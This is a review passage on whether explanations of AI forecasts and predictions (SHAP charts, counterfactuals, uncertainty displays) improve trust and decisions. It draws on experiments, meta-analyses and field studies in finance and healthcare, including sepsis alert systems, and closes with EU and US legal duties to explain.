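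The explanations could reveal that the model penalised borrowers who were women or not white. People who learned this were more likely to override the recommendation, which could cost them their bonus. When Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details or presented the explanations as purely financial, the difference between the groups faded. Chan interprets the avoidance as wilful ignorance rather than a general dislike of extra information. The bonuses were only $0.50 for the fixed payment and $1.00 for repayment, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, so the experiment cannot show how strongly a professional's salary or commission would affect the choice.

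A second experiment removed the question of fairness. The model had rated a loan as high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, free of charge, that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate.

After this, the amount participants were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, although the explanation should have become more valuable. It could tell them whether the gap was the reason for the rating, in which case the rating was probably too harsh, or whether it was not, in which case the certificate gave them little reason to discount the rating. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researcher guided them through this reasoning.

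Users of medical forecasts could make the same mistake. A nurse may know that a low blood-pressure reading came from a loose cuff. This undermines the forecast only if the network used the reading, and a faithful explanation could show whether it did. A nurse who stops looking for an explanation after learning about the cuff would go without one when it is most useful.

A smaller experiment on rental prices also found limited demand for explanations. In Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students set a price for an imaginary holiday rental, received advice from a human or an AI, and could ask for the reasons before making a final decision. Only half asked, and requests were less common when the advice came from the AI. Many of those who asked still kept their original price.

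### Who gives the advice

People's reliance on a forecast also depends on who appears to have made it. *Man vs. Machine* (Stradi and Verdickt, 2024) describes four experiments with 3,600 participants in total in the United States. Participants saw a forecast that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would return 5% over the next 12 months, and the researchers measured how far they moved their own expectations towards it. Participants moved less when an analyst had used AI, and they considered AI forecasts less credible. The University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) reports that participants believed human analysts most, then analysts working with AI, then AI alone.

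These experiments did not test explanations of the model. In the wording that Klement quotes in *Do you trust AI forecasts*, the AI version described a model trained on financial data and market trends, and added an assumption that the US economy would grow modestly and avoid a recession. It did not explain how the model arrived at 5%. Stradi and Verdickt also found that people were less likely to update their expectations when the model was more complex. This suggests that a detailed technical description could reduce reliance, but it doesn't show how an attribution chart would affect it.

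The strongest evidence from real customers comes from a German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on more than a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. The network, which was not a time series model, used seven facts about each loan, such as its size and the borrower's income, and was right 73% of the time.

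First, 27 of the bank's advisers assessed ten loans each, before and after seeing the network's risk ratings. Their assessments moved towards the network's, but their decisions about whether to invest still differed from the network's in 30% of cases. Their final recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the network's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23).

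The researchers then gave money to customers visiting two branches and invited them to invest in real loans. After making their decisions, customers saw advice and could change their minds. One group received the network's advice, a second received advice that an adviser had produced with the network, and a third received the same joint advice but was told it came from an adviser alone.

Customers followed joint advice from a human adviser and the network more than advice from the network alone, especially for riskier loans. Removing the mention of AI from the joint advice made no significant difference, so customers do not seem to have believed that a human and a machine together were more accurate than a human. A further online experiment suggested that they preferred the joint advice mainly because of emotional trust in the human adviser.

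Yang and colleagues found that customers were better off when they followed the joint advice more closely. This benefit depended on the quality of the advice, which was right for seven of the ten loans whether it came from the network alone or from an adviser using the network. If most of the recommendations had been wrong, the same reassurance would have cost the customers money.

The study did not vary explanations for advisers or customers either, but it gives a useful benchmark. Human involvement increased reliance without making the advice measurably more accurate, so an increase in reliance after an explanation is added is not evidence that the explanation was informative.

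In *The Role of Explainability In AI-Driven Financial Decision Making*, Ioannou, Tavalaei and colleagues (2026) compared a human adviser with AI advisers that gave clearer or less clear explanations. The adviser, the clarity of the explanation and the risk of the decision changed how strongly trust and the usefulness of the advice affected people's intention to follow it. The experiment measured intentions, so it cannot show whether people would have followed good advice and rejected bad advice.

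### Laypeople and professionals

Most participants in these experiments were laypeople who used the model only during the study. The professionals were the property experts and the bank advisers, and only the property experts saw explanations. SHAP values changed these experts' beliefs despite their experience. The comparison of beliefs does not show whether the experts' estimates became worse, as the lay investors' decisions did.

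None of these experiments tested traders, financial analysts or risk managers using forecasts in their normal work. Results from laypeople may not apply to these professionals, partly because they can learn from a track record. A trading desk, for example, can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, whereas participants in the share-trading experiment made four decisions and those in the borrower experiment got no feedback between decisions.

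Someone testing a model that predicts the direction of share prices correctly 51% of the time would need about 19,600 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level. A private investor who follows one share each trading day would need 78 years to collect them. A fund that forecasts 1,000 shares a day would have that many after 20 trading days, but it would need longer in practice because shares tend to rise and fall together, so the forecasts aren't independent.

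A fund can therefore base its trust mainly on measured performance and use explanations to look for faults such as an uncorrected share split. A private investor cannot realistically measure such a small edge from personal experience, and may have little to judge the forecasts by except the provider's reputation and the explanation on the screen. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation could therefore do the most damage to private investors, who would need decades of their own results to detect the problem.

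## Reviews and pooled results on explanations, trust and performance

Most of the experiments with clinicians and investors were too small to detect a modest effect of explanations. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects because it combines many experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. None of the meta-analyses and reviews below is limited to time series, so their evidence about deep forecasters is indirect.

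### Decisions with and without explanations

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles. Participants chose between predefined answers, and Haag compared how many they got right. The results are standardised mean differences, which are the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If that standard deviation is 15 percentage points, a difference of 0.09 is about 1.4 points and 0.52 is about 8 points.

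| AI with explanations compared with | Included | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support | All studies | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI-only support | All studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| AI-only support | Studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| AI-only support | Studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| AI-only support | Attribution scores | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
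| AI-only support | Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| AI-only support | Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The comparison against no support covers about 4,589 people, and the comparison against AI-only support covers 7,706. Most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions, and the explanations seem to add little. If scores are normally distributed, a random person with explanations would outscore a random person with AI-only support 52.5% of the time. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The borrower experiment, one of the larger ones, had 607 people in total.

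Even the difference of 0.09 may be too high, because studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. Haag checked each study for problems such as unclear randomisation and selective reporting, and rated 17 studies at low risk of bias, 12 as raising some concerns and four at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the difference falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the true average effect could be zero.

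Only attribution scores had a statistically significant benefit, but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide, and the differences between the three types of explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). Haag suggests that how well an explanation fits the task matters more than its type.

The meta-analysis measures accuracy, which can rise while calibration gets worse, as in the invented example of 100 forecasts. Haag excluded estimates on a continuous scale, such as blood pressure in mmHg. Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, as they did in the sleep-staging and sepsis-prescribing experiments. In some of the included studies, "AI-only" support came with a confidence score, so explanations were being compared with more than a bare prediction.

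### Reviews of trust and clinical use

Explanations are more clearly associated with trust than with accuracy, but the association is modest. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. This correlation does not establish that adding an explanation raises trust, because people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand.

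The evidence on clinicians is more limited. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles published up to March 2023 and found ten that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five studies and did not clearly change in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias. Their sizes ranged from two physicians to 295, so counting them equally is a poor way to judge the average effect.

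One of the ten studies used a clinical time-series model, which predicted antibiotic resistance in intensive care. Clinicians reported that SHAP explanations increased their trust, but the study did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Another study, with 41 physicians and pharmacists, examined advice on prescribing chemotherapy. Participants were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

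Medical imaging has more studies. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), explanations increased trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, and 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance. But many of these studies compared clinicians before and after they received AI support. In one, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but the assistance could have produced the whole gain without the explanations. These results are closer to Haag's comparison with no support than to the one with AI-only support.

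Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI in healthcare. Of these, 53 dealt with explanations or the display of uncertainty. Benefits appeared in 38 of the 53, while 22 found that some formats increased mental effort or led to over-reliance. (Some studies found both.)

Only 57 of the 140 studies measured trust. Of those, 41 asked people to rate their own trust, 17 observed behaviour and six measured calibration, with some using more than one method. Strong and colleagues classify 11 studies as showing trust that matched the AI's competence, so at least five of those classifications must rest on weaker evidence than a calibration measure. In one experiment that varied whether the advice was correct, clinicians who received explanations did better overall at following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.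 This is among the most favourable results for explanations, but Strong and colleagues also cite the experiment as an example of over-reliance or a related bias. An overall score can rise simply because people accept more advice, both correct and wrong.

Studies of sepsis models are especially likely to offer explanations without testing them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviews 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Of these, 64 included explanations, usually a SHAP ranking of inputs across all patients. Few linked the explanations to treatment decisions or clinicians' behaviour, though Mazza and colleagues do not give a number. Only three of the 75 tested a model prospectively, and only six mainly used deep learning.

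### Why explanations can raise or lower over-reliance

People may treat an explanation as a sign that the model is competent, and so check its advice less. But an explanation can also make the advice easier to check, so they may check it more. These effects can occur together and offset each other, which may explain why the average effect is so small.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong advice only if they make checking it easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. Suppose one forecast in five is wrong, and catching a wrong one saves five minutes of unnecessary work. A check that always reveals the error is worth up to one minute of a nurse's time. If an explanation cuts the check from three minutes to 30 seconds, the nurse has a reason to do it. A chart that puts nearly all the weight on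 one implausible blood-pressure reading could save that much time, because the nurse would know to look at the cuff. A chart that gives dozens of readings similar weight might make the check longer. In the sleep-arousal experiment, explanations nearly doubled the median scoring time.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for both effects in one experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. About half also saw SHAP scores. The researchers had altered some of the inputs so that the AI was right only half the time. On average, each participant gave up a right answer to follow wrong advice 1.0 times and a wrong answer to follow right advice 0.6 times, so the advice lowered accuracy overall.

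The researchers then estimated how participants' ratings of the AI's transparency related to these harmful changes. The results fit both accounts:

- Among people with similar trust in the AI, and similar views of its responsibility for the outcome, those who found it more transparent made fewer harmful changes (a path estimate of −0.26).
- People who found it more transparent also trusted its competence more and gave it more responsibility. Both were associated with more harmful changes (+0.43 together).

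The sum is +0.17, so perceived transparency was associated with more over-reliance overall. However, these estimates rely on ratings that participants gave after the task, and people who had often followed the AI may have rated it more highly for that reason. The experiment randomized only who saw the SHAP scores, and seeing them had a correlation of just 0.105 with harmful changes, which could easily be due to chance in a sample of 200 people. The experiment makes the competence account plausible but does not show that explanations caused over-reliance.

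*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for explanations that users could explore in conversation. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to resist incorrect advice, and the two effects offset each other.

### Showing uncertainty

A forecasting model can report its uncertainty instead of an explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the wording.

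Trust still affects whether people follow an AI's advice when they can see its confidence. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors each diagnosed 30 patients from written symptoms. They gave their own diagnosis first, then saw a simulated AI's diagnosis with an accurate confidence figure and could change their answer. Afterwards they learned the correct diagnosis and rated their trust from 0 to 10. When their first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise, and rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

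For a deep forecaster, the confidence figure may also be wrong, as it was for one forecast in the glucose study.

### Stating the model's limits

Developers can also warn users about a model's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such warnings with 418 people in the UK, who were not required to have medical training. Each person rated 15 AI predictions about skin lesions, each shown with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the influential pixels. Before starting, four groups saw either no examples, examples of confident predictions, examples of unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

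The researchers measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and six measures of the model's performance. The kind of example made no clear difference to trust. The warning about limits changed some ratings of individual predictions compared with showing no examples. The difference was significant on three of the six measures for trust ratings and on four for accuracy estimates. The warning did not clearly affect answers to a general trust questionnaire. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases.

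Ventura and colleagues conclude that the predictions people saw mattered more than what they learned beforehand. Which of the five sets of predictions people saw explained 31% of the variation in the calibration of their trust ratings, compared with 3% for the advance information. But much of the 31% could arise even if people ignored the predictions. If everyone always gave a rating of 70, they would look perfectly calibrated on a set in which the model is right 70% of the time, and be off by 20 points on a set in which it is right half the time. The gap was much smaller for the ratings themselves, where the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the information explained 5.4%.

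Every participant saw the pixel maps, so the experiment cannot show whether a warning works better than an explanation. Participants also gave ratings rather than acting on the advice.

### Deciding first and slowing down

Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice is a "cognitive forcing function", a design that makes them think for themselves. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance even when explanations were available. But it is not enough on its own. The people judging car prices and the doctors making diagnoses all decided first, and many still gave up correct answers. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje et al. (2026) compared showing advice during the task with showing it separately, and concluded that the best timing depends on the context.

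Srinivasan and Thomason compared explanations and delays using the same measures of reliance. Besides the doctors, they recruited laypeople to answer science questions, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each condition. They tried several ways of responding to a user's latest trust rating:

- When trust was below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. In these low-trust cases, rejection of correct advice fell by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident.
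- When trust was above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. Acceptance of wrong advice in these cases fell by 10% to 23%.
- When trust was above 8, laypeople had to wait ten seconds before making a final decision. This also reduced over-reliance, although it gave them no new information.
- When trust was below 5, laypeople saw a message that the AI was thinking. This had little effect.

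Giving supporting reasons every time worked less well and made the doctors' decisions less accurate. The timing of an explanation may therefore matter as much as its content. But GPT-4o wrote the reasons as arguments for or against each answer, and they could not describe the AI's reasoning because the AI was simulated and had none. The results show how arguments affect reliance, and may not apply to a chart of attribution scores. The method also requires users to rate their trust after every decision, because the researchers could not estimate it accurately from behaviour. An anaesthetist who receives a new forecast every fifteen seconds could not give a rating each time.

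In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose abandoning post-hoc explanations as a way to build users' trust and having experts verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes instead. This suits forecasting because predicted blood pressures or share prices can eventually be checked against the actual values. But users can't tell from a good record which forecasts to doubt. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, and they still accepted more of its wrong answers when their trust was high.

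## Interviews and observation in hospitals and financial firms

Interviews can show what people want from an explanation, and observation can show how they use a forecast in ordinary work. Neither method can measure how an explanation affects decisions, because there is no comparison group doing the same work without the explanation. People's accounts of their own behaviour can also mislead, as doctors' ratings of the explanations did in the sepsis prescribing experiment.

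Researchers seldom ask clinicians about the explanations. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 cardiac studies. Almost half of the studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% relied on feedback from healthcare professionals.

### Two explanations of the same alert

Two explanation methods often give different reasons for the same prediction, and a clinician who sees both sets of reasons might distrust both. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive-care units about this problem, online, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They used a model that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will trigger an early-warning score. The clinicians saw two patients' records, each with a correct prediction and two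 lists of its three main factors, one from each explanation method. For the first patient, one list put the vital sign that set off the alert at the top, and the other left it out. For the second patient, both lists included the vital sign that set off the alert, but at different ranks.

The disagreement did not worry the clinicians much. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient in light of everything else they knew. If both lists lead a nurse to check the same patient, the difference between them matters little at that point. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

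Agreement with their own views mattered more to participants. Twelve linked their trust to whether the tool agreed with their own thinking, and seven said that explanations should match the way they reason. One senior doctor preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth". These figures count the people who raised each theme in open conversation, so they do not establish which method the group preferred or how many people would choose a method only because it agreed with them.

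Choosing an explanation by fit selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness. Every prediction in the exercise was correct, so the study cannot show whether clinicians would use either list to catch a mistake. Rahman and colleagues recommend testing plausible predictions that conflict with clinicians' expectations.

The clinicians expected explanations to matter most to junior staff and when a tool is new. They thought the tool's track record would matter more later. But none of them had used an AI-driven support tool at work, so they were guessing about their future behaviour.

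### What clinicians ask for

For *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The six from intensive care imagined a model that updates a patient's risk of cardiac arrest every few minutes, which is the hypothetical system closest to a deep forecaster of vital signs. The clinicians wanted to know which measurements and which part of the patient's history had influenced a prediction, how certain the model was, and what information it lacked. They had little interest in seeing similar past patients when time was short. They saw explanations partly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, and an unfaithful explanation can serve that purpose just as well.

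*Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024) reports two group interviews with three resident doctors and four nurses from an intensive-care unit in Bristol. No consultants took part. The participants wanted to see trends rather than single values, and to get a short summary, with more detail on request, inside the software they already used. They preferred a list of supporting factors to an instruction. One doctor worried that a menu of three options would stop people from thinking of a fourth.

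A nurse in Bristol also pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is normal for most people but abnormal for some patients. An attribution chart would show this only if it used the patient's usual pressure as its baseline.

Haas and colleagues compared finished displays with 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany. Their model was a random forest that predicts the sudden worsening of heart failure from seven blood values. It used single laboratory results rather than time series, so the evidence is indirect. Everyone saw the same patient and the same prediction with three explanations:

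- a bar chart of SHAP scores
- a table of three counterfactuals, showing altered blood values and the risk the model would then predict
- an "anchor", which is a short rule stating that two blood values are enough to put the patient in the high-risk band

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, two chose the anchor and one chose the counterfactuals. They liked the bar chart because they could take it in quickly, and ten said the explanation agreed with their clinical judgement. But the methods were shown in different formats, so the ranking may reflect a preference for bar charts more than for Shapley values. Although only one person ranked the counterfactuals first, 12 spoke positively about their effect on trust, compared with 11 for SHAP and seven for the anchor.

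The interviews exposed misreadings that a rating scale would have missed. Six people at first took the three counterfactual rows for measurements at successive times, a mistake that would be even easier to make with a real time series. Others warned that a colleague might read the table as advice and give a transfusion because the model predicts a lower risk at a higher haemoglobin level. One cardiologist said a predicted risk of 83% meant little unless one knew how far it had risen.

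### When a graph replaced SHAP

People cannot always say in advance what they need. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a development team and three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital for 18 months, interviewing developers, sitting in on their meetings and observing in the clinic for 73 hours. The team's deep network predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a disorder of movement, from a three-minute video. It analyses movements rather than vital signs, so this study too is indirect evidence about forecasting models.

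The developers assumed that clinicians would need SHAP, LIME or a similar method before trusting the network, but their attempts to produce such explanations had not satisfied the clinicians. Asking the clinicians directly did not help either, because they found it hard to imagine using the system, even with mock-ups. The team therefore took the network into the clinic without any explanations to see what people would ask. As a precaution, the clinicians saw each prediction only after deciding on the infant's further care.

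The network predicted a risk of 1% for the first infant, and the clinicians agreed and asked no questions. It also predicted 1% for the second, but the clinicians had noticed slightly worrying signs and planned another examination. One of them asked to see what in the video the prediction was based on.

The developers then spent three days watching the clinicians work. When the clinicians disagreed about an infant, they replayed a ten-second clip until all three saw the same signs, barely describing them aloud. This led the developers to plot the network's prediction for each five-second window of the third infant's video. The overall risk was 8%, and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but usually means little on its own. They were satisfied and kept using the graph this way with later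 infants.

The network predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy for the eighth infant, but the clinicians judged the risk to be low. One clinician first thought she had missed something. She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which did not go very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but decided to monitor the child more closely. The team's software developer concluded that the network's output, rather than explainable AI, had convinced the clinicians.

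The graph explains only part of the prediction. If the network computes the overall risk from the windows, the graph faithfully shows which windows raised it, much as the trend and cycle in N-BEATS show the parts of a forecast. It does not show what the network responded to within a window. The clinicians identified the clenched fist themselves, and the graph would have looked the same if the network had reacted to a blanket or a shaking camera. The graph is better described as a more detailed display of the output that directs experts to evidence they can judge for themselves.

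Sporsem and colleagues warn that this can create an illusion of understanding. Clinicians may believe the network reasons as they do, and assume they are wrong when its prediction differs from theirs. Clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only when a child is one or two, so nobody yet knew whether the 76% was a useful warning or a false alarm. The study covered nine infants, and two of its authors were also informants.

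A similar display would be easy to add to a blood-pressure forecaster. A monitor could plot the predicted risk over the past hour above the pressure, heart rate and drug records, and an anaesthetist could look at the moment when the risk jumped. This display might help less than the one in Norway did, because the records may contain no visible sign of a fall in pressure that is still ten minutes away, whereas an expert can see signs of cerebral palsy in a video. An investor would find even less evidence in past share prices.

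### Sepsis alerts in daily use

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at an American hospital that used TREWS, a system that learns from series of past measurements to predict the risk of sepsis. TREWS offered feature-importance scores, but the clinicians had little time to explore them. None fully understood the model, and some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed limits. They did not think knowing the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. Their trust came from using the system, from colleagues' recommendations and from studies of its performance.

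At this hospital, TREWS was designed to alert staff only after the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Staff could then confirm the problem at the bedside, which may have made explanations less necessary. An earlier forecast would give them nothing to confirm. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians' suggestions included trial results and the experience of dismissing an alert for a patient who later developed sepsis.

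Other staff do object to opaque systems. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, reports that some distrusted alerts because of the algorithms' lack of transparency, frequent false alarms and complexity. The hospital in the TREWS interviews had unusually high adoption, so its staff may have been easier to satisfy.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how the designers of Sepsis Watch, a deep learning system at Duke University's hospital, replaced a continuous risk score with three coloured categories to reduce mental effort. Nurses monitor the display and pass their assessment on to emergency doctors. The colours are quick to read, but they don't show a rise in risk until it crosses into the next category.

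The best evidence about patients comes from TREWS and COMPOSER, a deep network that warns emergency nurses in San Diego. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the TREWS results, and *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports those for COMPOSER. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, gives a less encouraging figure for the widely used Epic Sepsis Model.

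| System | Response to alerts | Deaths among sepsis patients | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Staff evaluated 89% | 3.3 points lower | Alerts that staff confirmed within three hours, against the rest |
| COMPOSER | Nurses acknowledged about 94% | 1.9 points lower than expected | Periods before and after its introduction |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Staff at one health system acknowledged 13% | – | – |

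Both reductions in deaths are uncertain. Nobody randomly assigned TREWS alerts to a fast or slow response, and staff may respond faster when the signs are clear or the ward is quiet. After COMPOSER was introduced, 9.5% of sepsis patients died, compared with the 11.4% a statistical model projected. But the rate beforehand was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the projection that deaths would otherwise have risen. Only one of the two emergency departments had a significant fall in deaths.

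Neither comparison can isolate the effect of explanations. TREWS offered its importance scores whether staff responded quickly or slowly. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* presents heat maps of the measurements that raised COMPOSER's risk scores, but Boussina and colleagues compared periods with and without the whole alert, so any effect of the displayed reasons would be mixed with the effect of the warning. COMPOSER also marks a case as indeterminate when the patient is too unlike those in its training data. Staff can see from this label when not to rely on the system, but it does not explain any prediction. The randomised trial of low-blood-pressure warnings described earlier cannot show the effect of explanations either, because those warnings did not show how much each input contributed.

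To measure the effect of explanations alone, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients to alerts with or without them. Mortality would be an impractical outcome to use. Even if explanations reduced it from 10% to 9%, which would be a large effect, a trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Enrolling them all would take more than nine years at the rate the San Diego departments saw such patients. Researchers could find out much sooner whether explanations lead nurses to pass on more correct alerts and fewer false ones.

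The case of the Epic model suggests that explanations may be more useful before a system reaches the ward. According to the commentary, the model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, but in only 53% when it used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. It had largely learned to detect when staff already suspected an infection. A faithful explanation that gave high scores to test orders could have alerted a developer to this.

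### Lenders, insurers and compliance staff

There is less field evidence from finance, and most of it concerns decisions about individual customers. Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026), in *Designing effective explainable AI*, worked with a business lender and a car insurer. Seven professionals, including consultants and model developers, first scored possible requirements for explanations from 0 to 2. Helping people understand how to change a decision scored highest, at 1.8. Reducing over-reliance scored 1.5 and increasing users' confidence scored 1.3, though these two aims can easily conflict.

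The 11 requirements on the final list do not include faithfulness (whether an explanation correctly describes the model), although the top requirement depends on it. A rejected applicant who follows an unfaithful explanation could improve the wrong figure and be rejected again.

Three underwriters and three insurance consultants then compared several designs for each type of explanation. They tended to prefer designs they rated as easy to use (a correlation of about 0.5 at both companies). Their preferences correlated less with their ratings of trustworthiness (about 0.2), perhaps because they rated nearly all the designs highly for trustworthiness.

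A compliance officer, a developer and two consultants judged the same designs by dividing an imaginary $100 among them. For comparisons with similar past cases, they gave the most money to a design end users at both companies had ranked last. For decision rules, they narrowly favoured one that end users had ranked last or joint last. Maathuis and colleagues conclude that end users want concise explanations, while specialists often want complete ones. With only six end users and four specialists, this evidence is only suggestive. The specialists also noticed that some designs listed the risk factors but nothing in the customer's favour, which could encourage staff to accept a negative result without question. The sleep-staging display had a similar fault.

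CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) covers a wider range of jobs, but it is an analysis of needs rather than a survey. According to this analysis, compliance officers need traceable documentation and fairness measures, risk managers need stress tests, traders need breakdowns they can read at a glance, and customers need short explanations in plain text. For a forecast of loan losses, a stress test may well be more useful than attribution scores because it directly shows the effect of a change such as higher unemployment. Neither source shows how traders or risk managers use explanations of forecasts in their daily work.

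### Duties to inform and duties to explain

A company can tell a hospital or bank what data a forecasting model was trained on, how often it is wrong and when not to use it, without explaining any individual forecast. A legal duty to provide such information is therefore different from a duty to give reasons in an individual case. Researchers and industry bodies have summarised both kinds of duty, but their summaries cannot replace the official texts in force, including on when each duty takes effect.

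Maathuis and colleagues describe European requirements for explaining both AI systems as a whole and individual decisions. Information about the whole system, such as its training data, testing and instructions for use, can go in a manual. The EU's AI Act also requires that staff be able to oversee high-risk systems. When a significant decision about a person rests mainly on an AI output, that person is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation. On this description, a bank that refuses a loan because of a predicted default may have to explain the refusal. A forecast of the bank's total loan losses, or of a share index, would not trigger this duty because it is not a decision about a particular person.

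Sources disagree about the extent of any right to an explanation. CFA Institute describes the EU's data protection regulation as giving consumers an explicit right to an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on medical AI and found disagreement over whether the law creates such a right or only recommends explanations as good practice.

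CFA Institute describes a more specific duty for American lenders, who must give "specific and accurate reasons" when they refuse credit. This could be hard with an unstable attribution method, as in the credit example from Caraker and colleagues. Model-risk management, by contrast, deals mainly with the model as a whole. The documentation and stress tests that CFA Institute lists can show whether a loan-loss forecaster is fit for use without giving reasons for each forecast.

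Haas and colleagues write that European developers of medical devices generally need certification before they can evaluate a system in live clinical practice, and that to get it they must first show that the system is transparent and accountable. As they describe it, this requirement applies to the system and does not oblige developers to attach an attribution chart to every prediction. Before certification, developers can test explanations on prototypes, as Haas and colleagues did, or seek permission for a research study, as the Norwegian team did.
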